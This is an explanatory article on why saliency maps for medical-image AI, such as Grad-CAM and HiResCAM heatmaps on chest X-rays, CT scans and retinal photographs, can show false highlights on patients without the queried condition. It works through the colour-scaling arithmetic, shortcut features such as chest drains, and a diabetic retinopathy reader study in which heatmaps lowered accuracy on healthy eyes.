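# False highlights in AI explanation maps for medical images

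## What explanation maps are and when a highlight is false

An explanation map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is a coloured overlay on a medical image that shows how much each region contributed to an AI model's output for one disease or finding. In common colour schemes, red marks high importance and blue or purple marks low importance. Developers use these maps with models for chest X-rays, CT scans, retinal photographs and endoscopy. A red patch can appear on the scan of a patient who does not have the disease, and a clinician who takes red to mean disease would wrongly read it as a sign of illness.

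### From a scan to a score

The models being explained are mostly convolutional neural networks, programs that pass a grid of pixels through many layers of small filters. Training on labelled images sets the filters. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known example with 121 layers, trained on a public collection of more than 100,000 frontal chest X-rays. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and textures, and those in later layers respond to larger, more complex patterns. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs in the image.

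The final layer turns these grids into one score per condition by multiplying the feature maps by weights the network has learned for that condition and adding up the results. A standard function then converts each score to a number between 0 and 1, which developers treat as a probability. The full version of CheXNet has fourteen such outputs. They need not add up to 1, because a patient can have an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs at the same time. CT scans need an extra step because they consist of many slices. Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, scored each group of adjacent slices separately and averaged the scores. Someone also has to choose the cut-off that separates "present" from "absent".

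The labels in this kind of training apply to whole images. Software extracted CheXNet's labels from written radiology reports, so the network was trained on which X-rays were labeled with pneumonia, but not on where the pneumonia was. It had to find its own features for raising the score.

### What a map adds

An explanation map adds a location to a prediction that has none, such as a 0.81 probability of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse).

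The most familiar method is Grad-CAM, which the review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* counts among the most prevalent explanation tools in medical AI. As Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Grad-CAM*, the user picks a condition, and the method calculates how strongly that condition's score would respond to small changes in each feature map. It averages these responses into one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, discards negative values, and stretches the result over the image. The feature maps are coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper mainly describes, so the highlight is a blob.

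*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes Integrated Gradients, a method that calculates how much each pixel contributes to a network's score. The method starts with a black image, for which the score is close to zero, and changes it in small steps into the real image. At each step it measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and it combines these measurements into a contribution for each pixel. The contributions add up to the difference between the real image's score and the black image's score. Some contributions are negative, meaning that those pixels lowered the score.

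Both methods take the condition as an input. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM produces one map for "cat" and another for "dog", without checking whether the score for either was high.

### Why clinicians get to see one

According to Selvaraju and colleagues, the purpose of an explanation depends on how the model compares with people. When the model is much weaker, explanations help researchers find its failures. When it is about as good, they should help users trust it to an appropriate degree, and when it is better, they might help teach people. Draelos and Carin write that explanations in medicine are meant to let a physician verify an output quickly and to help catch models that rely on irrelevant information.

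Their example of the second aim is the pneumonia network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Maps showed that the network relied partly on metal tokens visible on the X-rays and on traces of image processing. These indicated which hospital system an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was much more common in some systems than in others.

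Sundararajan and colleagues also expected retina specialists to use maps with individual patients, to build trust in a network's predictions, settle borderline grades and get ideas for further testing. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* says a map lets a physician see whether the model relies on the same areas as the physician does.

These uses require different things of a map. A map that highlights a metal token is a success for a developer looking for irrelevant cues, but a specialist with a borderline retina needs one that highlights a lesion. Both get the same picture, and the usual wording does little to distinguish the two uses. For example, Rajpurkar and colleagues present their heatmap as "localizing the areas of the image most indicative of pneumonia", which a busy reader will shorten to "where the pneumonia is".

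### Three ways to a false highlight

A *false saliency response* is a visible highlight on a map for a queried condition that the patient's image does not show. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. The queried condition is the disease or finding for which the software computes the map, whether or not the model predicts it. A reference standard, such as the agreement of several radiologists, determines whether the image shows the condition. An image that lacks the condition by that standard is an absent-condition image. A highlight can be false by this definition even if the model's prediction is correct and the map represents the model accurately.

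Suppose a man's right lung collapsed last week. A surgeon inserted a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air (the pneumothorax), and the lung has expanded again. Today's X-ray shows the drain and no pneumothorax, but the software displays a pneumothorax map with a red patch on the right side of the chest. The patch could have three quite different causes.

The display may cause the false highlight. Suppose the model correctly reported pneumothorax as absent, giving it a probability of 0.04. Many programs rescale every map so that its largest value gets the brightest colour, however small that value was. Red then marks the most important region in that image, so some region will be red unless the whole map is blank. Draelos and Carin warn against reading red as a sign that the model predicts the abnormality.

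Or the model may be at fault. Suppose the probability was 0.81. Doctors treat pneumothorax with drains, so the two often appeared together in the training images, and a network can learn to use the tube as a sign of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) uses the term "shortcut" for such spurious correlations between image artefacts and diagnostic labels. The drain shortcut is well known and still being studied. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses it as a test case, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines it in a model trained on images and text. In our patient, the map colours the drain, which correctly shows what the model used. A reader who notices that the red follows a tube can see the model's error.

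In the remaining case, the map exists only because somebody asked for it. A radiologist opens a menu of fourteen findings and clicks on pneumothorax because the referral mentions it. Draelos and Carin describe this as a feature of their system, in which a physician "can query the model" about any abnormality and obtain a visualisation. The software computes the regions that did most to raise the pneumothorax score, and even an X-ray with a low score will usually have some regions that raised it a little. But the radiologist wanted to know where the pneumothorax is, and if there isn't one, the overlay should be blank.

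The display problem and the query problem often occur together, and all three problems produce the same red patch on the screen, but they need different repairs. A fixed colour scale, the same for every patient, would make the patch on the 0.04 image pale. Withholding the map whenever the model's output is "absent" would fix the query problem. Neither repair helps with the drain, because the score there is high and the strong colour matches it, so somebody has to retrain the model. Printing the probability beside the map would at least let the radiologist distinguish the model's error from the other two problems.

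### Faithful to the model, wrong about the patient

A map is *faithful* if it shows what the model used, whether or not the model was right. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) judges explanations by their distance from the locations used in the model's calculation, regardless of where the object is in the picture. People also want good *localisation*, which is how well the highlighted region matches the place where experts mark the disease.

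A map can have either property without the other. The map of the drain is faithful but localises nothing. Draelos and Carin object that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights locations that the network did not use, and such a highlight may still fall on a lesion by chance. Good localisation is therefore weaker evidence about a model than it seems. An illustration in *CheXNet* shows a patient with a right-sided pneumothorax and a chest tube, and according to the caption, the model detected the abnormal lung. It may have, but if the tube and the collapsed lung are on the same side of the chest, a coarse highlight over that side is consistent with a network that used either of them.

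A highlight outside the disease is not always a fault, either. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an object's surroundings can contribute to a prediction. Their map for a cabbage butterfly, for example, also highlights pixels on the leaf. They add that when a map looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the problem is in the model or in the method that produced the map.

Localisation cannot be judged on an image without the condition, because there is no expert outline for the highlight to match. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, on tuberculosis screening, describes heatmaps for normal images to which the model had given high probabilities, as part of an exploratory look at approximate localisation, although those images had no abnormality to localise. Faithfulness can still be judged. A perfectly faithful map can colour healthy lung, which looks like a finding in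 the patient even though the map correctly shows how the model reached its output.

The phrase "where the model looked" is misleading. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) defines a saliency map as a summary of where the classifier "looks", and the original's quotation marks are needed because a network has no gaze. It processes the whole image for every condition at once. When a radiologist's eyes rest on a spot, a colleague may infer that something there seemed suspicious. A highlight supports only the inference that the region mattered more to a particular score than other regions did.

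The same paper gives two stricter definitions: the smallest region that by itself allows a confident classification, and the smallest region whose removal prevents one. Both assume that there is a confident classification to explain. When the pneumothorax probability is 0.04, there is none, and under the second definition nothing would need to be removed, but the ordinary map still shows colour.

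Basic saliency maps do not distinguish pixels that support a condition from pixels that contradict it, as Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024) note in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*. A bright region on such a map could therefore be normal lung that kept the score low.

The recent review *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* cautions that explanations can be visually persuasive without being faithful. Even a faithful map can persuade a reader of something false about the patient. The 2024 systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* reports that maps have led physicians to diagnose disease in normal images.

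### Counting errors

Three measures of a diagnostic test help show how large the problem can get. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease who test positive. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease who test negative. *Prevalence* is the share of all patients who have the disease. The counts below are invented, but the prevalence is close to a real one. In the training data for *CheXpert*, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, 9.23% of studies are labeled positive for pneumothorax (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019).

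| 1,000 X-rays | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output "present" | 81 | 91 | 172 |
| Model output "absent" | 9 | 819 | 828 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The model has a sensitivity of 90% (81 of 90) and a specificity of 90% (819 of 910). Prevalence is 9%. More than half of the model's 172 positive outputs are still wrong because many more patients lack the disease than have it. At a prevalence of 1%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about eleven in twelve positive outputs would be wrong.

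Suppose the software displays a pneumothorax map for all 1,000 X-rays and every map has a bright region somewhere. The maps for the 910 X-rays without a pneumothorax are then all false saliency responses. The model misclassified 91 of these X-rays and correctly classified the other 819. Those 819 false responses do not appear in the table, because sensitivity and specificity describe the model's output, not the map. If the software withheld the map whenever the output was "absent", the 91 would remain, one for every ten patients without the disease.

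A system that checks for many findings has more opportunities to produce false highlights. CheXpert covers twelve diseases and abnormalities, besides a label for medical devices and one for "no finding". The label shares that Irvin and colleagues give for those twelve add up to an average of fewer than two positive labels and between nine and ten negative ones per study (the rest are uncertain). A radiologist who viewed all twelve maps for a typical patient would mostly see maps for conditions that the patient does not have.

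## Normal CT scans and the arithmetic that colours them

On a scan from a patient with no disease, every highlight is false. Draelos and Carin discuss such scans in an appendix to their work on chest CT. Their network, AxialNet, scores a scan for 80 findings, and they call a scan normal if it has none of the findings on their label list. Normal scans cannot be very common in their data, since 70.9% of the test scans have a lung nodule. But many scans lack a particular finding. Only 2.9% of the test scans have a pneumothorax, so a physician who opened the pneumothorax map for every scan would be viewing a map for an absent condition about 97% of the time.

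How the software turns the network's numbers into colours largely determines whether those 97 maps show any red. That calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### From gradient to colour

Grad-CAM uses a condition's raw score $s$, before it is converted to a probability, and the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last. Let $A^f_{ij}$ be the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $f$. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* gives the calculation as follows.

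1. For every cell of every feature map, the software computes the gradient $\partial s/\partial A^f_{ij}$, the rate at which the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients over all $N$ cells of a feature map, which leaves one weight per map: $\alpha^f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \partial s/\partial A^f_{ij}$.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds up the results: $M_{ij} = \sum_f \alpha^f A^f_{ij}$.
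4. It sets every negative cell of $M$ to zero, an operation that programmers call ReLU.
5. It rescales the remaining values to run from 0 to 1, in effect dividing them all by the largest, so the largest always gets the brightest colour.

For a CT volume, step 2 averages over depth as well as height and width. The first three steps are about the network, and the last two prepare a picture that makes regions that raise the score easy to see. Step 5 is per-image normalisation, after which the map no longer shows whether its largest value was originally 6 or 0.006.

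The average in step 2 causes a separate problem. A feature may raise the score in one part of the image and lower it in another, and Grad-CAM gives it the same weight in both places. HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin developed, leaves out the average and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_f \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^f_{ij}}\, A^f_{ij}$$

A hypothetical network shows how HiResCAM and Grad-CAM differ. Suppose its only feature map is [[4, 1],[1, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row, and the gradients are [[-2, 1],[1, 1]]. HiResCAM multiplies the two cell by cell and gets [[-8, 1],[1, 1]], which shows that the top left cell strongly lowered the score. Grad-CAM first averages the gradients to 0.25, then multiplies each cell of the feature map by that average and gets [[1, 0.25],[0.25, 0.25]], so the cell that lowered the score most receives the brightest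 colour. On a scan without the disease, that cell could mark the tissue that led the network to the right answer.

HiResCAM's cells add up to the score, apart from a constant, if the software applies the method to the last convolutional layer and only one fully connected layer follows. The fully connected layer multiplies every cell by a learned weight and adds up the products, so the score is $s = \sum w^f_{ij} A^f_{ij} + b$. The gradient of each cell is its weight, so the cells of the unprocessed map sum to $s - b$. The constant $b$, called the bias, is a number that the network learns for each condition and adds to the score of every scan. AxialNet also averages scores over slices, and Draelos and Carin prove that the sum still holds, with each weight divided by the number of slices.

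Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map, after rescaling, in networks that average each feature map down to one number just before the final layer. Many common networks do this, including the ResNet and DenseNet families. CheXNet is a DenseNet, so the objection to Grad-CAM does not apply to it. In networks that end in several fully connected layers, neither method guarantees that the map highlights only places the network used. Draelos and Carin reviewed eleven earlier medical imaging studies and judged that in nine of them a map could highlight places the network had not used. Three of those nine had published maps. Draelos and Carin picked the studies as examples, so nine in eleven is not an estimate for the whole field.

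Draelos and Carin also compared the two methods on real images. On everyday photographs, Grad-CAM's distance from the locations the network used was above zero for all twenty kinds of object. HiResCAM's was exactly zero, but this follows from the algebra and is not an experimental finding. A more informative test had 42 online workers compare 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made which. For most kinds of object, they more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger (for dogs, in 71% of answers against 14%). On CT scans, some Grad-CAM maps for lung findings coloured the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM coloured the lung. Draelos and Carin suspect that the network has features for "light grey", a shade present in hazy lung and more so in the heart.

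None of this protects a healthy patient from a red patch. HiResCAM also goes through steps 4 and 5.

### Four cells

Draelos and Carin show the effect with toy four-cell maps. In a true negative, where the network correctly rejects the finding, the unprocessed map might be [[-3, 1],[-4, 1]]. Setting the negative values to zero and rescaling gives [[0, 1],[0, 1]]. In a false positive, the unprocessed map might be [[2, -1],[4, 2]], which becomes [[0.5, 0],[1, 0.5]]. The processed map for the correct answer has two cells in the brightest colour, one more than the map for the wrong answer.

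In that example, the true negative already peaked at 1, so rescaling didn't change it. The next example uses invented numbers and a bias of zero to compare a diseased scan with a healthy one.

| | Diseased scan | Healthy scan |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the four cells | [[6, 1],[2, -1]] | [[-3, 0.1],[-4, 0.1]] |
| Score (their sum) | 8 | -6.8 |
| Probability | 99.97% | 0.11% |
| After removal of negatives | [[6, 1],[2, 0]] | [[0, 0.1],[0, 0.1]] |
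| After rescaling | [[1, 0.17],[0.33, 0]] | [[0, 1],[0, 1]] |

Both maps peak at 1, although the healthy scan's peak was 60 times smaller before step 5. The network rejected the disease because of the -3 and the -4, which step 4 deleted. That left two contributions of 0.1, too small to matter to the score, and step 5 scaled them up to 1. A radiologist who saw only the two overlays would probably worry more about the healthy patient, whose map is half red.

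Draelos and Carin write that red marks the values that are relatively more positive, even if they are not literally positive. This does not quite match their own procedure, which removes negatives in step 4, so that every red cell has raised the score at least a little. Their description fits a program that skips step 4 and stretches each map from its lowest value to its highest. Such a program would turn [[-3, -1],[-4, -2]] into [[0.33, 1],[0, 0.67]] and paint the -1 red, although every cell in that scan lowered the disease score. With step 4, the same scan would give an empty map. Two products that both advertise "Grad-CAM heatmaps" could therefore differ on the same healthy patient, one showing red and the other nothing, and a buyer would have to ask how the display code handles negative values to find out.

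AxialNet processes a CT scan as 135 groups of three slices, and software could rescale the map across the whole volume or separately for each slice. Rescaling across the volume may leave most slices of a healthy scan pale, but rescaling each slice gives every slice with even one positive cell its own patch of full red, so a radiologist scrolling through the chest sees one patch after another. The same problem arises when software colours image regions by their similarity to a phrase and rescales each map.

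Draelos and Carin accept that highlights on a normal scan could in theory mean something, for instance by marking tissue that looks a bit like disease, but they see little pattern in practice. Their evidence is thin. They show maps from one normal scan, some for findings that the network correctly rejected and some for findings that it wrongly reported, and they give no count over many scans. They also say that nobody can explain what a Grad-CAM map of a normal scan means, because the method may colour regions that did not raise the score.

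### One colour scale for all scans

As a remedy, Draelos and Carin consider keeping the negative values, dropping the rescaling and using the same colours for the same numbers on every CT scan. They expect a true negative to come out mostly purple and a false positive mostly red.

The two scans from the table can be coloured on a scale that runs from purple at -6 through green at 0 to red at 6. The diseased scan's largest contribution is now red. On the healthy scan, the -3 and the -4 fall in the blue and purple part of the scale and the two cells of 0.1 are green, so the false highlight is gone.

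A fixed scale reduces contrast because it has to leave room for the most extreme scan in the collection, whereas rescaling each map uses the full range of colours on every scan. Suppose that one patient has a contribution of 60 and the developers stretch the scale to run from -60 to 60. All four cells of the diseased scan then fall between 49% and 55% of the way along it. The lesion would be a slightly different green from the tissue around it, even though the network gave the disease a probability of 99.97%. Developers can cap the scale, for example by clipping values above a certain percentile, but somebody has to choose the cap. Each condition also has its own weights, so a scale that suits pneumothorax may be useless for nodules. A fixed scale colours the healthy parts of the scan too, which makes the anatomy underneath harder to see unless the software leaves values near zero transparent.

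The dominant colour on a fixed scale is also less informative than it seems, because the map of a false positive can be mostly purple. For example, invented contributions of [[7, -1], [-1, -1]] with no bias give a score of 4, although three of the four cells are on the purple side. Lesions are often small, so a network that mistakes a vessel for a nodule may well produce a similar map with a single red spot.

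Bias can also produce a map with no purple cells when the network's output is "absent". Because few scans in the training data have a rare condition, the network can learn a strongly negative bias for it. Suppose the bias is -3.5, which on its own gives a probability of about 2.9%, the share of AxialNet's test scans with a pneumothorax. A scan with contributions of [[1, 0.5],[0.5, 1]] then has a score of 3 - 3.5 = -0.5 and a probability of 38%. With a cut-off at 50%, the output is "absent", although every cell raised the score. The colours show how much the image added to the score, but the reader also needs to know the bias to tell whether that was enough to reach the cut-off.

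The fixed scale still looks like the better choice for a scan without the condition, because it keeps a contribution of 0.1 from looking like a contribution of 6. Draelos and Carin present the fixed scale as a hypothetical change to the definition of HiResCAM and do not test it with readers, so we don't know how many more lesions readers would miss because of the lost contrast.

### What an empty map can mean

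An explanation map can be empty even when the network has detected disease with near certainty, although an empty map would seem to be the ideal result for a healthy scan.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if something in the image changed a little. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) explains that when the output is already close to its maximum, it has almost no room to rise, so the gradients are nearly zero. This is called the vanishing gradient problem, and it first came up in training neural networks.

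If a network turns each score into a probability $p$ with the usual S-shaped function, computing gradients of $p$ instead of the raw score multiplies every gradient by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when the probability is 50%. For the diseased scan in the table, it is about 0.0003, which shrinks the scan's largest contribution from 6 to 0.002. The factor is just as small when the probability is near zero, so contributions shrink for a confident "absent" as well as for a confident "present".

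The colour scale then determines what the reader sees. Rescaling each map cancels the factor, because it is the same for every cell, unless the computer has rounded the probability to exactly 1 and the factor to exactly 0. On a fixed scale the factor remains, so a contribution of 1 in a borderline scan would appear as 0.25, more than a hundred times the value for the obvious lesion. Anyone who uses a fixed scale to remove false highlights therefore needs to compute the map from the raw score, or the clearest cases of disease will look empty.

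Using the raw score does not fully remove the problem because, as Lucas and colleagues point out, any layer of the network can saturate. They repeat Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a one-input network that computes $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x, 0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient method assigns the input no importance, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. If $x$ were the amount of fluid around a lung, the map would mark a small effusion and leave a large one blank. Changing the colour scale cannot fix this, because rescaling zero still gives zero.

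Integrated Gradients avoids this problem because its steps from the blank image to the real one pass through the part where the output is still rising. In the example, it correctly gives $x$ a contribution of 1. RSI-Grad-CAM applies the same idea to the inner layers of a network. It feeds in a series of images between the blank one and the real one, multiplies each cell's gradient by the change in that cell at every step, and uses the totals in place of Grad-CAM's gradients. Lucas and colleagues report that this makes the maps better focused and more numerically stable.

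These methods help when a map fails to mark disease, but they can still colour a healthy scan. Integrated Gradients compares the scan with a black rectangle, which is not a picture of a healthy chest. If the rectangle scored -7 and the healthy scan scored -6.8, the method would distribute a positive total of 0.2 among the pixels, and rescaling would turn some of them red. Lucas and colleagues raise a related doubt about inner layers, where it is unclear which values should represent the absence of a feature.

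An empty overlay can therefore appear either because every region of the scan counted against the disease or because the network was so certain of the disease that its gradients vanished. These are opposite results for the patient, but the overlays look identical, so the reader needs the network's output in words or numbers to tell them apart.

### Evidence that is not in the image

Even if the software did all of this well, it would still be hard to draw a map of why a finding is absent. A radiologist who rules out a pneumothorax follows the edge of the lung and finds no gap between it and the chest wall. The reason for "absent" is the missing gap, which has no location. The network's reason can also lack a location. If all contributions in a scan are zero and the bias is -3.5, the score is -3.5 and the output is "absent" entirely because of a constant that is the same for every patient.

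In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested maps on this problem by building networks that had to rely on a known feature. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds' appearance could not predict the label. Then they altered only the images with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network could score well only by detecting the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained this way, 70 classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. For these networks, a good map should put nearly all of its colour in the altered region.

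None of the five methods they tried, including Grad-CAM, did so consistently. SHAP did best. It estimates each region's share of the output by comparing versions of the image with and without that region. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP put an average of 69% of its total attribution there. An evenly coloured map would have put 40% there.

The maps also tended to do better on images with a watermark than on images without one, even though the missing watermark was the reason for the negative output. Zhou and colleagues think that the network looks for the watermark and defaults to "negative" if it finds none. They add that some mapping methods test a region by covering it up, which can hide a watermark but cannot create one. They conclude that maps may mislead people about the true reason for a negative prediction. Bird photographs with artificial watermarks are very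 different from CT scans, but the test was easy in an important respect, because the evidence, when present, was always of one known kind, whereas a disease can look different in every patient.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to judge whether such a map is correct. Zhou and colleagues describe a watermark that appears at the top edge of positive images and the bottom edge of negative ones. A network may output "negative" because the top edge is bare. A map that colours the bare top edge would then be correct, although a person would see nothing there. Similarly, on a CT scan without a pneumothorax, a correct map could colour the normal edge of the lung because the network used it to reach its output.

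Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of something if its activation falls when that thing appears in the image. A network can build such a neuron by combining a negative connection from a detector for the thing with another source of activation that keeps the neuron on when the detector is inactive. That source can be a constant or another feature of the image.

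An explanation map can mislead when a network's output for the absence of one feature gets its activation from other features. Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to sort images into those with a green pixel and those without. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, which had no bearing on the answer. The output for "no green pixel" learned to take its activation from these other colours and to switch off when green appeared. When Integrated Gradients was applied to an image without green, it highlighted the other coloured pixels. Those pixels did supply the activation, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the network had recognised something in them.

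Chest X-ray software trained on CheXpert's "no finding" label can contain an output of this sort. A map for that output could highlight normal anatomy that keeps it active, without indicating the diseases whose absence led to the result. Outputs for single diseases can also encode absences, since one disease may be more likely when the signs of another are missing.

Large networks for everyday photographs also seem to use the absence of a feature as evidence. For each neuron in the last main layer, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most strongly and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In the network VGG19, average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with a random patch and to 0.94 with a patch chosen because it suppressed the neuron. Merely disturbing the image therefore explains little of the larger drop.

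The proposed remedy is to compute the map for a condition on images from other classes. When the map for the "no green pixel" output is computed on an image that has a green pixel, that pixel gets a negative value, which reveals what the output depends on. Similarly, an "absent" output would be explained with scans of patients who have the disease. This shows a developer what the network checks for, but it doesn't give the radiologist a map of the patient on the screen.

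Developers can correct a network considerably better when they account for what it infers from missing features as well as visible ones. In a public collection of skin photographs, harmless lesions often appear next to coloured patches, and networks learn to treat a patch as a sign of a harmless lesion. Hesse and colleagues recreated this by adding artificial patches to all the harmless training images, then applied a standard correction that penalises the network for relying on the patch when it outputs "harmless". The corrected network was right 77% of the time on average on test images without patches, but it recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when patches were added to them. It still treated a missing patch as evidence of cancer. An ordinary map could not have shown this on a malignant lesion without a patch, because there was no patch to colour. Penalising both uses of the patch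 raised recognition of malignant lesions with patches to 43%. It also raised accuracy on images without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained without the misleading patches.

The method roughly doubled the computation needed in this experiment, which had two classes, and the computation grows with the number of classes. Hesse and colleagues also warn that attribution maps are noisy and that a negative value does not by itself prove that the network has encoded an absence. For a network like AxialNet, with 80 findings and volumes of 405 slices, a developer would have to choose which absences to look for.

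## Healthy eyes in a diabetic retinopathy reader study

Only an experiment with clinicians can show whether a coloured patch on a healthy scan changes a diagnosis. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) ran one with photographs of the retina, reported in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's small blood vessels caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it on a five-step scale from none through mild, moderate and severe to proliferative, the stage at which abnormal new vessels grow. A single microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel that looks like a red dot, is enough for a grade of "mild".

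Five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one retina fellow graded 1,796 images from 1,612 diabetic patients. In the unassisted condition, they saw only the photograph. In the grades-only condition, they also saw a bar chart of the model's predictions for the five grades. In the grades-plus-heatmap condition, they saw the photograph, the bar chart and an explanation map made with Integrated Gradients. Retina specialists had already agreed on the correct grade for each image. Ehsan Rahimy, an ophthalmologist on the team, says in Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019) that 70% of the images showed no retinopathy, which is about 1,260 images.

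### Better on diseased eyes, worse on healthy ones

With grades and a heatmap, readers became more accurate on patients with retinopathy (P < 0.001) and less accurate on patients without it (P = 0.006). An answer counted as accurate only if it matched the correct grade exactly. The P value is good evidence that accuracy fell on healthy eyes, but the abstract gives no percentage or interval to show by how much.

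*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) gives percentages for diseased eyes from an earlier version of the analysis, which had nine readers and 1,804 images. The table lists them above Sayres and colleagues' final results for detecting moderate or worse disease. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | Unassisted | Grades only | Grades plus heatmap |
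|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grade correct, diseased eyes (earlier version) | 47.5% ± 5.6 | 56.9% ± 5.5 | 61.5% ± 5.5 |
| Sensitivity, moderate or worse (final version) | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) |
| Specificity, moderate or worse (final version) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

Most of the benefit came from the grades. The heatmap added 4.6 points of accuracy on diseased eyes, less than the margin of error on either figure, and 1.2 points of sensitivity. Sayres and colleagues conclude that for most cases the heatmap did not make the assistance more effective. Taly and colleagues list the exceptions: diseased eyes for which the model's prediction was uncertain, poor photographs, and proliferative disease with signs that readers often overlook, such as scars from laser treatment.

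Healthy images outnumbered diseased ones by seven to three, so a loss of about 2 points on healthy eyes would cancel a gain of 4.6 points on diseased ones in overall accuracy. But missing disease is the more serious error, since a patient whose proliferative retinopathy goes unnoticed may lose their sight, while a healthy patient graded "mild" faces extra check-ups and some worry.

It is also uncertain how much of the drop the heatmap caused, because readers in that condition also saw the model's grades, some of which were wrong. Sayres and Krause (2018) write in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* that the model came from their group's earlier study, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. In that study, the model had a specificity of 91.7% for mild or worse disease, so it reported retinopathy in about 8% of healthy eyes. Some readers may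 therefore have followed a wrong grade that the heatmap seemed to confirm, and others may have distrusted a correct "no retinopathy" grade because the heatmap highlighted part of the retina. Only the second kind of error comes from the map alone. Separating the two would require the readers' results on healthy eyes, split by whether the model's grade was correct.

### How accuracy fell while specificity held

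Sayres and colleagues report that sensitivity rose "without a corresponding drop in specificity". Ophthalmology 360's *More on Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* gives specificities of 97%, 96% and 96%. Both statements seem to contradict the finding that readers did worse on healthy eyes.

Most of the conflict disappears once we look at the threshold. Specificity here is the share of eyes with no retinopathy or mild retinopathy that readers graded below "moderate". A healthy eye graded "mild" still counts as a correct negative, but it counts as an error in the five-grade accuracy. With invented numbers for 1,000 healthy eyes:

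| | Graded none | Graded mild | Graded moderate or worse | Exact accuracy | Specificity, moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 930 | 36 | 34 | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| With heatmap | 900 | 66 | 34 | 90.0% | 96.6% |

Thirty more patients receive a diagnosis they should not have, and the specificity is the same.

Rounding also obscures a fall in specificity from 96.6% to 95.5%, which means the false-alarm rate rose by about a third, from 3.4% to 4.5%. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, between 95.9% and 96.1%, but the same readers worked in all three conditions, and a slight overlap between paired results does not rule out a real difference. Some healthy eyes may therefore have crossed the threshold too.

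Any healthy eye that was graded wrongly was graded too high, because no grade is lower than "none". The scale alone doesn't show whether those wrong grades were "mild". *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes the result of the study as overcalling.

It is plausible that they ended up at "mild", but this is an inference. It would explain why accuracy fell while specificity for moderate or worse disease barely changed. One red dot is enough to diagnose mild disease, and a highlight over a speck in the photograph could easily suggest one. In the earlier study of the model, image artefacts accounted for 20% of the cases in which ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the specialists' agreed grade. The specificity for mild or worse disease would settle the matter, because it equals exact accuracy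 on healthy eyes. Sayres and colleagues calculated sensitivity and specificity at several levels of severity, but their abstract gives only the figures for moderate or worse.

### Confidence, time and practice

Readers rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and according to Rahimy, it rose with each layer of assistance. If confidence also rose on healthy eyes, it did so even as readers made more mistakes on them.

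Assistance also slowed the readers down, whether or not the eye was diseased. The researchers had not told them they were being timed. Nale (2018) reports in *Deep learning methods extend physician expertise* that Sayres, at a conference that year, put the delay at 10 to 30 seconds per image in the nine-reader version. For 1,000 images, that adds about three to eight hours of work, most of it on healthy eyes if 70% of the patients have no retinopathy.

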